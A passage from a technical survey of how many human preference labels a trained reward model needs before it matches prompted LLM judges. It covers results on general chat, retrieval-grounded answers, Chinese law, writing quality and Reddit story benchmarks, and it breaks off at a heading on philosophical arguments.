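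Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), at OpenAI, did find a minimum training-set size in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion weights, using a 6-billion-weight reward model in place of human labellers. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same data gave the same result as one, while four times as many comparisons gave a much better one. Larger models didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass that threshold, but Gao and colleagues add that this contradicts other internal findings and may be an artefact of their set-up.

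The threshold has not held up well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion weights, a 70-billion-weight reward model as the stand-in for people, and training sets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model they sampled many responses, kept the one it scored highest, and measured how far the stand-in rated that response above an average one. With M comparisons, the best gain closely followed

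gain = a + b·√(log M)

The formula fits well (R² of 0.97 to 0.99 with noise-free labels), and about three of the ten training-set sizes behind each fit were around 2,000 or below, so there is little sign of a flat stretch up to 2,000. The smallest set was also unusually poor, because its 600 comparisons came from only two prompts and allowed only one update of the weights. A set of 600 comparisons spread over 600 prompts would probably do better.

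The square root of a logarithm comes from a selection problem. M comparisons are enough to compare every pair among about √(2M) responses and find the best. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of m responses exceeds the average by an amount that grows roughly as √(2 log m). With 500 comparisons we can find the best of 31 responses, about 2.1 standard deviations above average. With 50,000 we can find the best of 316, about 2.9 above. A hundred times as many labels therefore adds 0.8 standard deviations. According to Aouad and colleagues' formula, half of the improvement over the range they measured comes before about 10,000 comparisons.

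The most likely reason for the change is the starting model. Lin and colleagues found that the slow start of a learning curve ends sooner for stronger pretrained models, and the GPT-3 models of 2022 were much weaker than Qwen3. None of these experiments includes a prompted judge, so they provide some evidence about the shape of the learning curve but none about where it crosses a judge's score.

### Trained reward models and prompted judges on the same benchmarks

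Reward-model benchmarks include prompted judges. In most of *RewardBench 2* (2025), a scorer has to find the best of four responses. A judge can see all four and choose, or rate each one separately from 1 to 10. Judges that rate responses separately often give several the same number, and a two-way tie for the top earns half a point, so this format can make a judge look worse than it is. In part of RMB, the scorer also picks the best of several responses for helpfulness or harmlessness. *JudgeBench* (2024) uses difficult pairs of responses on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. The prompted judge sees both responses together, while a reward model scores each alone.

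The strongest trained models in a broad comparison on these benchmarks are from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). They trained eight reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion weights with the Bradley–Terry loss on 26 million pairs. The table gives some of their results, in per cent.

| Scorer | RewardBench 2 | RMB, best of N | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 64.9 | 66.1 | 59.8 |
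| Claude Opus 4, prompted | 76.5 | – | – |
| o3-mini at high effort, prompted | – | – | 86.2 |
| Earlier Skywork 27B, 80,000 pairs | 75.3 | 61.5 | 66.5 |
| Skywork-V2 0.6B (Qwen3) | 61.3 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| Skywork-V2 8B (Qwen3) | 78.2 | 76.2 | 73.4 |
| Skywork-V2 8B (Llama 3.1) | 84.1 | 82.5 | 80.0 |

On RMB, even the smallest new model scores higher than both GPT-4o and the earlier Skywork model, which is 45 times its size, but on RewardBench 2 it scores lower than both. The two 8-billion-parameter models were trained on the same pairs but differ by about six points on each benchmark, so the starting model matters a good deal even with 26 million labels.

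These scores are each for a single training-set size, but together they give rough bounds on the crossover. On the original RewardBench, an easier test, prompted GPT-4o scores 86.7. The 70-billion-weight model that Wang and colleagues trained on 6,766 pairs scored 92.7, so for a model that large, the crossover with GPT-4o on that benchmark is below 6,766 pairs. But Liu and colleagues warn that gains above about 80 on RewardBench often don't carry over to other benchmarks.

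The crossover comes much later on a broader average of six benchmarks, which predates RewardBench 2. GPT-4o averages 71.4, and the earlier Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 80,000 pairs, averages 68.7. An early version of the new Llama model passed the best previous open reward model, which averages 73.3, after about 290,000 pairs. If the two training sets were equally good, the crossover for this starting model would lie between 80,000 and 290,000 pairs, but they were not, so the true range is probably wider. The 290,000 figure also comes from partway through one training run, and a run planned for that many pairs might have done better.

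The quality of the pairs mattered as much as their number. Liu and colleagues started from 40 million public pairs and kept 26 million. Human annotators checked a small part, and language models judged many of the others with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt. When the researchers added 12 million pairs without this checking, the model did no better than the one they began with. With a learning curve that flat, a reward model that starts below the judge's score never overtakes it.

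One round of human checking raised the average score by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 points when they also had written guidelines, a search engine and language models. Filtering by language models alone, without human examples, added 0.1 points.

Lambert wrote in his book that prompted and other generative judges tend to trail trained reward models on such benchmarks. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) finds that reward models with a scoring head also do better overall than generative judges on long responses, although most of them get only about 70% on mathematical reasoning. The prompted judges in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and a current one would shrink or reverse the trained models' lead.

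### What an encoder can do

All the Skywork models are generative language models with a scoring head. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) instead used both sizes of ModernBERT and trained separate models for chat, reasoning and safety on public preference pairs.

The method combines a fill-in-the-blank prompt, layer freezing and DoRA. The encoder reads an instruction, both responses and a closing sentence with a blank for the number of the better response. This format matches ModernBERT's original training, so it uses what the model already does well. A standard classification head did worse in early trials. The lower layers, which hold general knowledge of language, stay fixed while the upper ones learn the task. DoRA is a variant of LoRA that splits each weight matrix into a magnitude and a direction and uses small added matrices to adjust the direction. Pan noticed large gains from DoRA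 on reasoning but did not test the three parts separately.

| Scorer | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists, 400M each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| One 400M model for everything | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Older DeBERTa reward model, 400M | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 | 64.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 93.0 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 86.4 |

The specialists and the prompted judge tie on average, but the specialists lead by 6.5 points on reasoning (here, maths and code) and 7.7 on safety (mostly knowing when to refuse), and trail by 14 on chat. Pan suspects that large language models benefit from their conversational training, and some extra training on conversations did raise the chat specialist's score to 83.9. She also blames a shortage of good public chat pairs. The single model's result suggests that one encoder of this size could not learn all three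 kinds of judgement well at once.

The comparison slightly favors the encoders because they see both responses together, while reward models in the official RewardBench test score each response alone. The encoders also can't score a single response, so finding the best of 16 takes at least 15 comparisons. Many models already score above 90 on the original RewardBench, the benchmark used here, so the encoders' 91% is not good evidence that they would do as well on the harder reasoning pairs in JudgeBench.

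### Narrowing the domain: answers from retrieved documents

A few thousand pairs can improve a reward model considerably when the task is narrower. Many assistants retrieve documents and answer from them. A good answer sticks to the documents, and if they don't contain the answer, the assistant should say so. Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025) built 4,000 training pairs for this task in *RAGferee*, using a public set of search questions. Seven families of open models wrote the answers, and DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, labelled them for relevance, factual accuracy and proper refusal. The researchers then fine-tuned four models of 7 to 24 billion weights with a scoring head.

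The 24-billion-weight model scored 75.2% on ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs that draws partly on human annotations. The best general reward model, trained on 80,000 pairs, scored 59.7%. SFRJudge, a 70-billion-weight judge trained on 680,000 pairs, scored 51.4%, and OpenAI's o1, a prompted reasoning model, scored 55.3%.

Coman and colleagues also measured their four models' average accuracy at different training-set sizes. With 500 pairs, the average already beat most of the general reward models, and with 1,000 it beat every earlier scorer, including o1. It peaked at 4,000 pairs. By the published numbers, the crossover with o1 comes at 1,000 pairs or fewer.

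Those numbers come from two different scoring rules. A judge that compares two responses has to choose the right one in both orders, so guessing gets 25%. A reward model scores each response once, so guessing gets 50%. If o1 is right in both orders on 55.3% of pairs, its accuracy averaged over the two orders is between 55.3% and 77.7%. The upper limit is 55.3 + 44.7/2, which assumes o1 was right in one order on all the remaining pairs. The fine-tuned model's 75.2% falls inside that range, so we can't tell from the overall scores which is better.

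Some of the categories can. The table applies the same calculation to them.

| What the pair tests | o1, possible range | Fine-tuned 24B |
|---|---|---|
| Answering when the documents hold the answer | 96–98 | 92.4 |
| Refusing when they don't | 48–74 | 81.6 |
| Sticking to the documents (questions) | 84–92 | 87.2 |
| Brevity (questions) | 15–58 | 76.5 |

The fine-tuned model does better on refusals and brevity however the results are interpreted, while o1 is better at recognising that an answerable question should be answered. Refusal and brevity depend on the conventions of this task, much as hate speech did in the previous section. A prompt could state both conventions, which might close part of the gap without any labels.

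Coman and colleagues also fine-tuned the same four models to write out their choice, as o1 does, which allows a direct comparison under one rule. The best model reached 53.9%, up from 37.3% before fine-tuning. It beat SFRJudge, which scored 51.4% with five times as many weights and 170 times as many training pairs, but stayed below o1's 55.3%. In this format, there was no crossover with o1 at 4,000 pairs.

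The gains did not carry over to RAG-RewardBench, a second benchmark for the same kind of task, where the fine-tuned reward models scored 59 to 63% and the general ones reached 74%. Coman and colleagues blame the benchmark. When they removed its documents, the general models lost only about four points and their own models improved, which suggests that the right choice seldom depends on the documents. The argument is reasonable, but it also shows how narrow the new skill was. A team whose users care about general quality as well as faithfulness would have lost some accuracy by switching to the fine-tuned models.

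### Legal answers, where more pairs helped less

The results for law are quite different. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 pairs of answers to questions on Chinese law, and human annotators confirmed each preference. The best prompted judge, Claude Opus 4.7, got 86.9% right. Most general reward models with a scoring head got between 63% and 71%. The exception was the Qwen3 version of Skywork-V2 with 8 billion weights, which got 78.1%.

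Huang and colleagues then trained their own reward models, using GPT-5.2 to score answers against reference answers. This gave them 6,000 pairs from a public legal dataset and 33,000 from exam questions. They fine-tuned each of two small models in two ways, once with a scoring head and once as a judge that writes out its verdict, trained by rewarding correct verdicts.

| Starting model | Prompted only | Head, 6,000 pairs | Head, 39,000 | Written verdict, 6,000 | Written verdict, 39,000 |
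|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7 | 68.4 | 73.0 | 76.2 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.8 | 73.0 | 72.6 | 63.8 | 70.8 |

Compared with prompting the same small model, the crossover for Qwen2.5-7B with a scoring head lies below 6,000 pairs. For Qwen3-8B with a scoring head, it lies above 39,000, if there is one. Qwen3-8B has a higher baseline to match because it scores ten points more than Qwen2.5-7B when prompted. Fine-tuned to give written judgments instead, Qwen3-8B beats its prompted version by half a point at 6,000 pairs, which is well within chance on 1,331 test items, and by a more convincing 3.3 points at 39,000. No fine-tuned model in the table matches Claude Opus 4.7, and the closest is eight points short.

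Comparing the two training sets doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the larger set is mostly exam questions and the smaller one has none. That difference may be why the Qwen2.5 model with a scoring head did no better with 33,000 more pairs.

There may also be little room to improve on the best judge. In a blind check on 5% of the pairs, two human annotators agreed 84% of the time, excluding ties. The benchmark's labels are cleaner than that agreement rate would imply, because it keeps only pairs on which the human and automatic verdicts matched. Even so, a judge at 87% can't be very far from the highest accuracy that label noise allows.

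Adding a reference answer to the prompt raised the untuned Qwen3-8B from 75.7% to 82.3%, a larger gain than any of the training produced. With a reference answer, the untuned Qwen2.5-7B reached 71.1%, slightly below the 73.0% of its best trained version, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 91.8%. A lawyer with a few hours for such a project may do better to write reference answers than to compare pairs, at least when the same questions come up repeatedly.

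A second benchmark, also called LegalRewardBench, is more favourable to small training sets. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) built 940 training pairs on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, which test whether an answer sticks to the retrieved documents. Their best training mix improved accuracy by up to 25.6 points over the same small model scoring each response by the probability it assigned to the text. That baseline is far weaker than a prompted judge, so the gain doesn't show where the crossover lies. But it agrees with the results from *RAGferee*. When a task has a rule that general models often break, such as refusing to answer when there is no evidence, even 1,000 pairs can teach it.

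### Labels for the task and labels inherited from elsewhere

Skywork-V2's 26 million pairs and RAGferee's 4,000 pairs measure different things, though a table that lists them side by side can suggest they are comparable. Someone with a legal chatbot who downloads Skywork-V2 has collected no labels. The crossover in task labels is the number of judgements that person needs to collect. The scorer's gain from judgements that other people made about other responses is a separate quantity, but it affects the crossover by changing where the learning curve starts.

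The legal results allow a fairly direct comparison, because two of the models started from Qwen3-8B and used a scoring head. The one trained on 26 million general pairs scored 78.1%, five points higher than the one trained on 39,000 legal pairs, which scored 73.0%. For answers from documents, task-specific training gave better results. Training on 4,000 task pairs gave a score more than 15 points higher than training on 80,000 general pairs, and the gap was even larger against 2.4 million general pairs.

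Inherited labels seem to help when the task rewards the same things as ordinary chat, and can do harm otherwise. General annotators tend to prefer an answer to a refusal. On questions that the documents can't answer, an 8-billion-weight reward model trained on 80,000 general pairs preferred the refusal only 8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on the task labels first has to reverse that preference.

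Askell and colleagues had run into the same problem. Their extra training stage worked about five points better at 500 pairs when it used only "good" and "bad" labels than when it used a full ranking. They suspected that a model has to unlearn a ranking that differs from the new task's, and tested this on lists of symbols. A model first trained on a badly scrambled order learned the correct order more slowly than one without that training.

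Someone with few labels would most likely want to take a good general reward model and fine-tune it on a few hundred or a few thousand task labels. Askell and colleagues in effect did this in 2021, and it helped. Franzone and colleagues got their best legal result by mixing legal pairs with general pairs about answers from documents. But neither Coman and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report starting from a strong general reward model, so there is no learning curve for this approach. I expect its crossover to come earlier than theirs on legal questions, but perhaps not on refusals.

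### Where prompted reasoning models still lead

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and this makes a large difference on JudgeBench. OpenAI's o3-mini scores 74.8 at low effort, 81.9 at medium and 86.2 at high. The best 8-billion-weight Skywork-V2 model trained on the 26 million pairs scores 80.0, which is above o3-mini at low effort but below it at medium. Whether there has been a crossover at 26 million pairs therefore depends on o3-mini's effort setting.

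The lead comes entirely from coding and reasoning, two of the four categories. At high effort, o3-mini scores 100% on coding, compared with 78.6% for the reward model, and 89.8% on reasoning, compared with 75.5%. The reward model is slightly ahead on maths and well ahead on knowledge, by 76.6% to 67.5%. A judge that can work through a problem step by step can check which of two programs is right, while a scoring head has to produce its score in one pass. Longer reasoning helps less with recalling facts. Going from low to high effort raised o3-mini's score by 20 points on reasoning and by 4.5 on knowledge.

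Legal questions fit this pattern. Turning off the chain of thought lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by less than a point, and Qwen3-8B did slightly better without it. Claude's lead over the small models was largest on questions of legal knowledge, so the lead probably comes more from knowledge than from longer reasoning. The part of the judge's score that comes from knowledge rises with each new release. GPT-5.5 scored 3.1 points higher than GPT-5.2 on the legal benchmark, about as much as Qwen3-8B gained from training on 39,000 legal pairs.

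## Writing quality: models trained on 1,000 expert edits

Newer LLM judges know more law, but it is less clear that they recognise good prose better. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) fine-tuned an encoder on 1,000 expert-edited paragraphs, and it beat prompted o3 by ten points on their benchmark. They tested only one training-set size, so the result can show at most that the crossover lies below 1,000 edits, and whether it shows even that depends on which parts of the benchmark we count.

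### From one edit to four training points

The edits come from LAMP, a collection of 1,282 AI-written paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction, each 150 to 400 words long. An experienced writer improved each paragraph by cutting or rewriting weak phrases, with about eight edits per paragraph. Both versions have a quality score from 1 to 10. In the published example, the score rises from 3.3 to 7.0. Chakrabarty and colleagues used 1,000 of the paragraphs for training, 67 for validation and 215 for testing.

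Each edited paragraph yields four training points. Two are comparisons between the original and the edited version, one for each order, and the edited version is the right answer both times. Including both orders stops the model from learning that the better text always comes second. The other two points are ratings, one for each version. The 4,000 training points therefore contain 1,000 preferences and 2,000 scores. The number to compare with other studies is 1,000, the number of paragraphs somebody had to edit.

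Both kinds of point train the same model, ModernBERT-Large. It pools its output for all the tokens of a paragraph into a single vector v. The rating head is an ordinary scoring head, with weights w and a constant c, except that the function σ keeps its score between 1 and 10:

score = 1 + 9·σ(w·v + c)

The loss is squared error. The pairwise head has no weights of its own. It takes the cosine similarity of the two paragraphs' vectors, u and v:

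cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u|·|v|)

This is an odd choice because the similarity of u to v equals that of v to u, so the formula alone can't distinguish the better paragraph from the worse one. It can work because the encoder processes both paragraphs together, in order, so training can make the vectors similar when the first paragraph is better and dissimilar when the second is. The encoder averaged 67.7% on the benchmark when trained on comparisons alone, 73.4% when trained on ratings alone, and 74.3% when trained on both.

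### The benchmark scores

The Writing Quality Benchmark combines five datasets into 4,729 judgements, each a choice between two texts. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last row is the unweighted average of the five sets.

| Test set | Texts compared | Judgements | Encoder | o3 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, 5 examples | AI detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | published authors and AI imitations | 1,120 | 99.8 | 67.7 | 7.5 | 39.5 | 100.0 |
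| LAMP | AI drafts and edited versions | 1,206 | 72.6 | 41.4 | 37.8 | 40.3 | 56.5 |
| Art or Artifice | *New Yorker* stories and AI versions | 144 | 80.6 | 85.4 | 56.2 | 68.8 | 72.6 |
| Style Mimic | famous authors and student imitations | 300 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 47.7 | 67.3 | 47.3 |
| LM Arena | AI responses, judged by the public | 1,959 | 51.0 | 59.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 | 48.4 |
| Average | | | 74.3 | 64.3 | 40.9 | 54.3 | 65.0 |

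Chakrabarty and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B in several ways, and the best version averaged 70.2%. The earlier Skywork 8B reward model averaged 60.5%. Training on labels from chat helped somewhat, but less than training on 1,000 expert edits.

GPT-4o's 7.5% on Synthetic Mirror is far below chance. Reversing its verdicts would give 92.5%, so it can reliably tell the two kinds of text apart but prefers the AI's. A prompt can state the right preference, and including five labelled examples raised its score to 39.5% and its overall average from 40.9% to 54.3%. More examples brought no further gain. Another way to put expert labels into a prompt is a rubric tuned on expert writing, covered later.

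Two of the five test sets favour the encoder, LAMP because it comes from the same source as the encoder's training data, and Synthetic Mirror because it always compares human writing with AI writing. On the other three sets, the encoder averages 66.3% and o3 70.8%, so the encoder does not overtake o3 at 1,000 edits.

o3's lead on those three sets comes mostly from one of them. Art or Artifice has only 72 different pairs, each counted in both orders, and they come from 12 writing prompts. Each score there has a standard error of about five points, as large as the gap between the two models. On Style Mimic they tie. On LM Arena, o3 leads by 8.6 points, which is well beyond chance. Chakrabarty and colleagues suspect that LM Arena is hard because its labels come from the public and are noisy. But the labels hold more than the encoder found in them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*,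 trained Gemma 3 12B on 60,000 preference pairs of many kinds, and it reached 65.2% on the same 1,959 pairs. Someone who trusts only experts could fairly call the encoder and o3 level outside the training distribution.

### Good writing or human writing

The AI detector in the table is Pangram, a commercial tool that estimates whether an AI wrote a text. It wasn't trained to judge quality, yet its average of 65.0% is slightly above o3's. It is nearly perfect on pairs with one human text and one AI text, and close to chance on other pairs.

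Art or Artifice contains more human–AI pairs than the 25% that Chakrabarty and colleagues report. Each prompt has one human story and three AI versions, so three of the six possible pairs include the human story. A detector that got those three right and chose at random on the rest would average 75%, close to Pangram's 72.6%, so removing Synthetic Mirror doesn't remove the problem.

The encoder could also have learned to detect AI-sounding text. In every training pair, the worse text is a raw AI draft and the better one is the same draft with some of its AI habits removed. A model that learned only to measure how much a text sounds like AI would do well on LAMP and almost perfectly on Synthetic Mirror, even though none of its training paragraphs were written entirely by a human.

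The encoder learned more than how to detect AI text. It beats Pangram, an AI-text detector, by 16 points on LAMP and by 20 on Style Mimic, where neither text comes from an AI. But o3, and GPT-4o with five examples, do just as well on Style Mimic, so the encoder has no advantage over a prompted judge there. The prompted models may have an unfair advantage on that test, because they could have seen the famous authors' paragraphs during training.

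The encoder did worse in tests by other researchers. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) had scorers pick the best of four stories, most of them AI-written. The encoder was right 24.0% of the time, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o and 25% for guessing. The comparison favours prompted judges, because language models voted on most of the rankings before people checked them. Even so, a scorer that measured writing quality in general should have beaten chance. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) compared the encoder's scores with human verdicts on whether a text was "slop", meaning low-effort AI prose. The correlation was 0.25 for news articles and 0.15 for a set built on search queries. For news, the scores correlated more strongly, at 0.48, with the number of faulty passages that annotators had marked.

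Xia and colleagues ran into the same shortcut when they built their own reward model. Training directly on human stories against AI stories converged quickly but gave poor results, which they attribute to the gap in quality and surface differences between the two. For part of their data, they therefore had two AIs continue a story and showed only one of them the human author's continuation. Both texts then come from an AI, and the guided one is usually better. Training on about 100,000 pairs from several such methods raised Qwen3-8B from 53.5% to 75.0% and Llama 3.1 8B from 24.3% to 61.4%. Qwen3-8B therefore overtakes GPT-4o at some point below 100,000 pairs, while the Llama model would need more, if it does so at all.

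In a later experiment, Chakrabarty and colleagues added paragraphs to the training set and scored them by who wrote them, without rating each one individually. They gave a score of 10 to each of 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, and 7.5 to each of 80 published paragraphs by writers from MFA programmes (graduate courses in creative writing). The retrained model gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9 and language models working from short prompts medians of 4.8 to 6.6. Authors outside the training set also scored highly, which the researchers present as evidence of generalisation, but a model that had learned to reward human authorship would produce the same result.

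Current judges could probably match the encoder on Synthetic Mirror without labels. According to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), the best models can tell from a single text whether a human or an AI wrote it. A prompt could tell such a judge to prefer the human-written text. If o3 had scored 99.8% on Synthetic Mirror, its average would have been 70.7% instead of 64.3%, and nearly all of the encoder's remaining lead would come from LAMP.

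### Nine professional writers

The best evidence for the encoder comes from a test that compared only AI-generated texts. Chakrabarty and colleagues generated 100 drafts with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, covering fiction, non-fiction and marketing. For each draft, a model fine-tuned on the LAMP edits produced 20 revisions. The encoder scored them, and the researchers discarded any that scored below the draft. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a randomly chosen revision and the highest-scoring revision without knowing which was which. Three writers judged each set of three texts.

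The top-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, against 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the draft. A random revision was only slightly better than the draft, so most of the improvement came from using the encoder to choose the revision. The writers agreed with the encoder on 66% of all pairs, and on 72.2% of pairs whose scores differed by more than a point. An individual writer agreed with it only 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point, and 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart. Anyone who wants to act only on clear cases can therefore use the score difference to identify them.

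Authorship can't explain this result, though the encoder may still have chosen the revision that sounded least like AI. If professional writers also prefer that revision, the shortcut does little harm here. No prompted judge chose among the same 20 revisions, so the test doesn't show where the crossover lies. It shows that 1,000 edits were enough to train a useful selector for AI drafts, but o3 might have selected just as well.

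### LitBench: 43,827 pairs of Reddit stories

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) avoided the human-or-AI problem by comparing stories that people had posted on Reddit in response to the same writing prompt. They labelled the story with more upvotes as the better one. They kept stories with at least 10 upvotes, dropped pairs whose upvote counts were within 25% of each other, and required the winner to have been posted later, so that extra time on the site couldn't explain its lead. They also removed pairs until the longer story won as often as the shorter one. This left 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs.

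Two trained models, a Llama 8B reward model with a scoring head and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that picks the better story, both reached 78%. The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%. To make the comparison fair, Fein and colleagues tried several prompts for the judges on 500 labelled pairs, including prompts that asked which story would get more upvotes. For models of this size, the crossover with Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore lies below 43,827 training pairs.

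In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on the LitBench pairs and 6,000 pairs of short greetings. The models first write criteria suited to the prompt, then choose between the two texts.

| Qwen3 model | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.7 | 72.8 |
| 1.7B | 54.3 | 77.6 |
| 4B | 66.6 | 79.6 |
| 8B | 68.8 | 80.7 |

The smallest model ends almost exactly level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its crossover is at about 43,000 pairs. The larger models must have passed Claude with fewer. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 21,000 of the pairs and got 79% on 1,000 held-out pairs. Their test set differs from Fein and colleagues', but if the two sets are about equally hard, the crossover for a model of that size is below 21,000 pairs.

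Careless labelling can prevent a crossover. Fein and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 395,000 pairs without the rule about posting times, and its accuracy levelled off at 65%. When they applied the timing rule but didn't balance lengths, the model reached 70% with 1.03 million pairs and mostly picked the longer story. Neither version would match a judge with 73% accuracy, however many labels it was trained on.

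Fein and colleagues also ran their best LitBench model on all five parts of the Writing Quality Benchmark, which gives a direct check on what the 1,000 edits taught. It scored 50.2% on Synthetic Mirror, 47.8% on LAMP, 47.2% on Art or Artifice and 53.8% on LM Arena. Because it had trained only on human stories, it had not learned to mark down AI prose. On Style Mimic, the all-human set, it scored 66.8%, about the same as the encoder trained on the 1,000 expert edits. The edits and LitBench's 43,827 upvote pairs therefore produced similar accuracy on a comparison that neither model had trained for, although 150 distinct pairs are too few to rule out a real difference of several points.

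The Reddit model was also less useful for sorting AI stories. Fein and colleagues took its highest- and lowest-scoring stories from 64 per prompt, and crowd workers preferred the higher-scoring one only 56.4% of the time. The professional writers' 66% is higher, though they were judging single paragraphs and their pairs were less extreme. Each label on AI drafts seems much more useful than a Reddit label for choosing between AI drafts.

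### Following the brief

Good writing can also mean following the instructions in a request. Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, built a test of this without human preferences. They took writing requests with five requirements, such as a given tone or length, and had DeepSeek-R1 answer each request with all five included, then with one, two, three and four left out. The correct ranking orders the five answers by how many requirements the model had seen.

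A Qwen2.5-7B reward model, trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs made in the same way, put all five answers in the right order for 78.0% of requests. Prompted Qwen2.5-72B, ten times the size, scored 78.7%, and the 7B model before this training scored 60.9%. The 0.7-point gap between the trained model and the 72B model is about four of the 550 requests. The trained model had a slightly higher rank correlation, at 94.6 against 93.6. These scores, from a single training-set size, put the 7B model roughly at its crossover with the 72B model.

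Human annotators got 79.4% of the rankings entirely right, so both models are close to the noise ceiling and a better judge would have little room to score higher. Training on general chat pairs did not teach this skill, as the Llama version of Skywork-V2 got only 32.9%. The labels cost almost nothing because a program can create them by leaving out requirements, but the method works only for qualities that someone can write down as requirements.

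### Do written explanations help?

In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiments, training a generative model with written explanations helped a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an explanation for each label, guided by five examples from two professional writers. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 57.6% when trained on comparisons alone and 67.3% when also trained to write the explanations. It did best, at 70.2%, when the explanations were part of its input during training but not during testing. This is surprising, because an explanation that calls the second paragraph tighter reveals the answer, so a model could learn to rely on the explanation and ignore the paragraphs.

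In LitBench, Fein and colleagues found that training a model to write explanations like GPT-4.1's before choosing lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%.

I think the main reason is how much each model had left to learn from its teacher. With 1,000 edits, Llama was barely above chance, and an explanation contains far more information than a label because it can describe the faults the edits removed, such as clichés and strained metaphors. About three-quarters of Llama's gain came from Synthetic Mirror and Art or Artifice, where spotting typical AI faults helps most. In LitBench, training on 43,827 labels had already made the model more accurate than GPT-4.1, which scores 70% as a judge. Copying GPT-4.1's reasoning seems to have moved the model's judgements back towards GPT-4.1's. Reddit readers also reward surprise and jokes, which are harder to explain than a cliché.

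Accuracy also depends on the training method. A model trained to copy explanations spends most of its training learning to predict their words, and very little learning to predict the verdict. Reinforcement learning can avoid this by letting the model write its own reasoning and rewarding it only when the verdict is right. Raychev and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-4B, which scored 60.0% untrained, 64.7% after learning to copy a 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning, and 83.2% after reinforcement learning. The labels came from their fine-tuned Qwen3-32B instead of people, so they are more consistent than upvotes, and the 83.2% isn't comparable with LitBench's 78%. Higher accuracy did not always make for a better training reward, as a later section explains.

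Fine-tuning on human explanations can also lower accuracy. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned two models on human critiques of chat responses, LitBench accuracy fell from 62.8% to 60.5% for Qwen3-4B and from 67.0% to 63.8% for Gemma 3 12B. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts, with a bonus for critiques that covered the right points, which raised accuracy to 65.7% and 69.6%. But DPO, which trains on preference pairs without judging the critiques, had already reached 64.3% and 69.3%, so most of Gemma's gain did not come from better explanations.

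*Beyond Correctness* (2025) gives stronger evidence that reasoning helps. Its test set, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,800 pairs of AI-written texts in English and Chinese, selected so that neither text has factual errors or is much longer than the other. Reward models with a scoring head averaged 52.7% accuracy, and prompted judges averaged 53.9%. A 7-billion-parameter reward model that reasons before choosing reached 81.8% on the English pairs.

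That last number is an outlier. Two reward models from the same family, which also reason first, got 56.8% and 62.5% on English, and the best prompted judge got 68.7%. Two of the four scoring-head models have identical English scores in seven of eight genres, probably because of a copying error, so the scoring-head results also need some caution. None of the reward models had trained on these preferences, so the comparison can't show a crossover. The encoder trained on 1,000 edits can't generate explanations, but it still has the highest average on the Writing Quality Benchmark among the models that Chakrabarty and colleagues tested.

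### Judges from 2026

Newer judges have so far shown little sign of doing better than older ones on creative writing. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a sample of WritingPreferenceBench, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58.4%, Qwen3-Max 58.8% and GLM-5.1 59.1%. The much smaller Qwen3-32B scored higher than all of them, with 63.9% when it used reasoning and 61.6% when it didn't. Adding a rubric raised GPT-5.2's score to 57.2% and made almost no difference to the others.

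If judges improve this slowly on matters of taste, a crossover measured on writing should stay valid longer than one measured on law or reasoning. The evidence for this is thin because the judges tested are no longer the strongest models. Li and colleagues' 2026 results on LitBench and LM Arena cover only open models of up to 14 billion parameters, so the 73% that trained models have to beat on LitBench still comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. A current judge that reached 81% would beat every model trained on the full set of 43,827 pairs.

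## Philosophical and AI safety arguments: fine-tuning on about 300 expert ratings

LitBench used thousands of Reddit votes, but few people can judge whether an objection to a theory of consciousness succeeds, and each verdict takes them several minutes. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) reports fine-tuning an open model with 27 billion weights on about 300 such verdicts. This closed about half the gap between the model's error before fine-tuning and that of Claude Opus 4.8. Because the experiment covers roughly one training-set size, it bounds the crossover for weaker judges but doesn't show where it lies for the best ones.

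### Rating objections instead of conclusions

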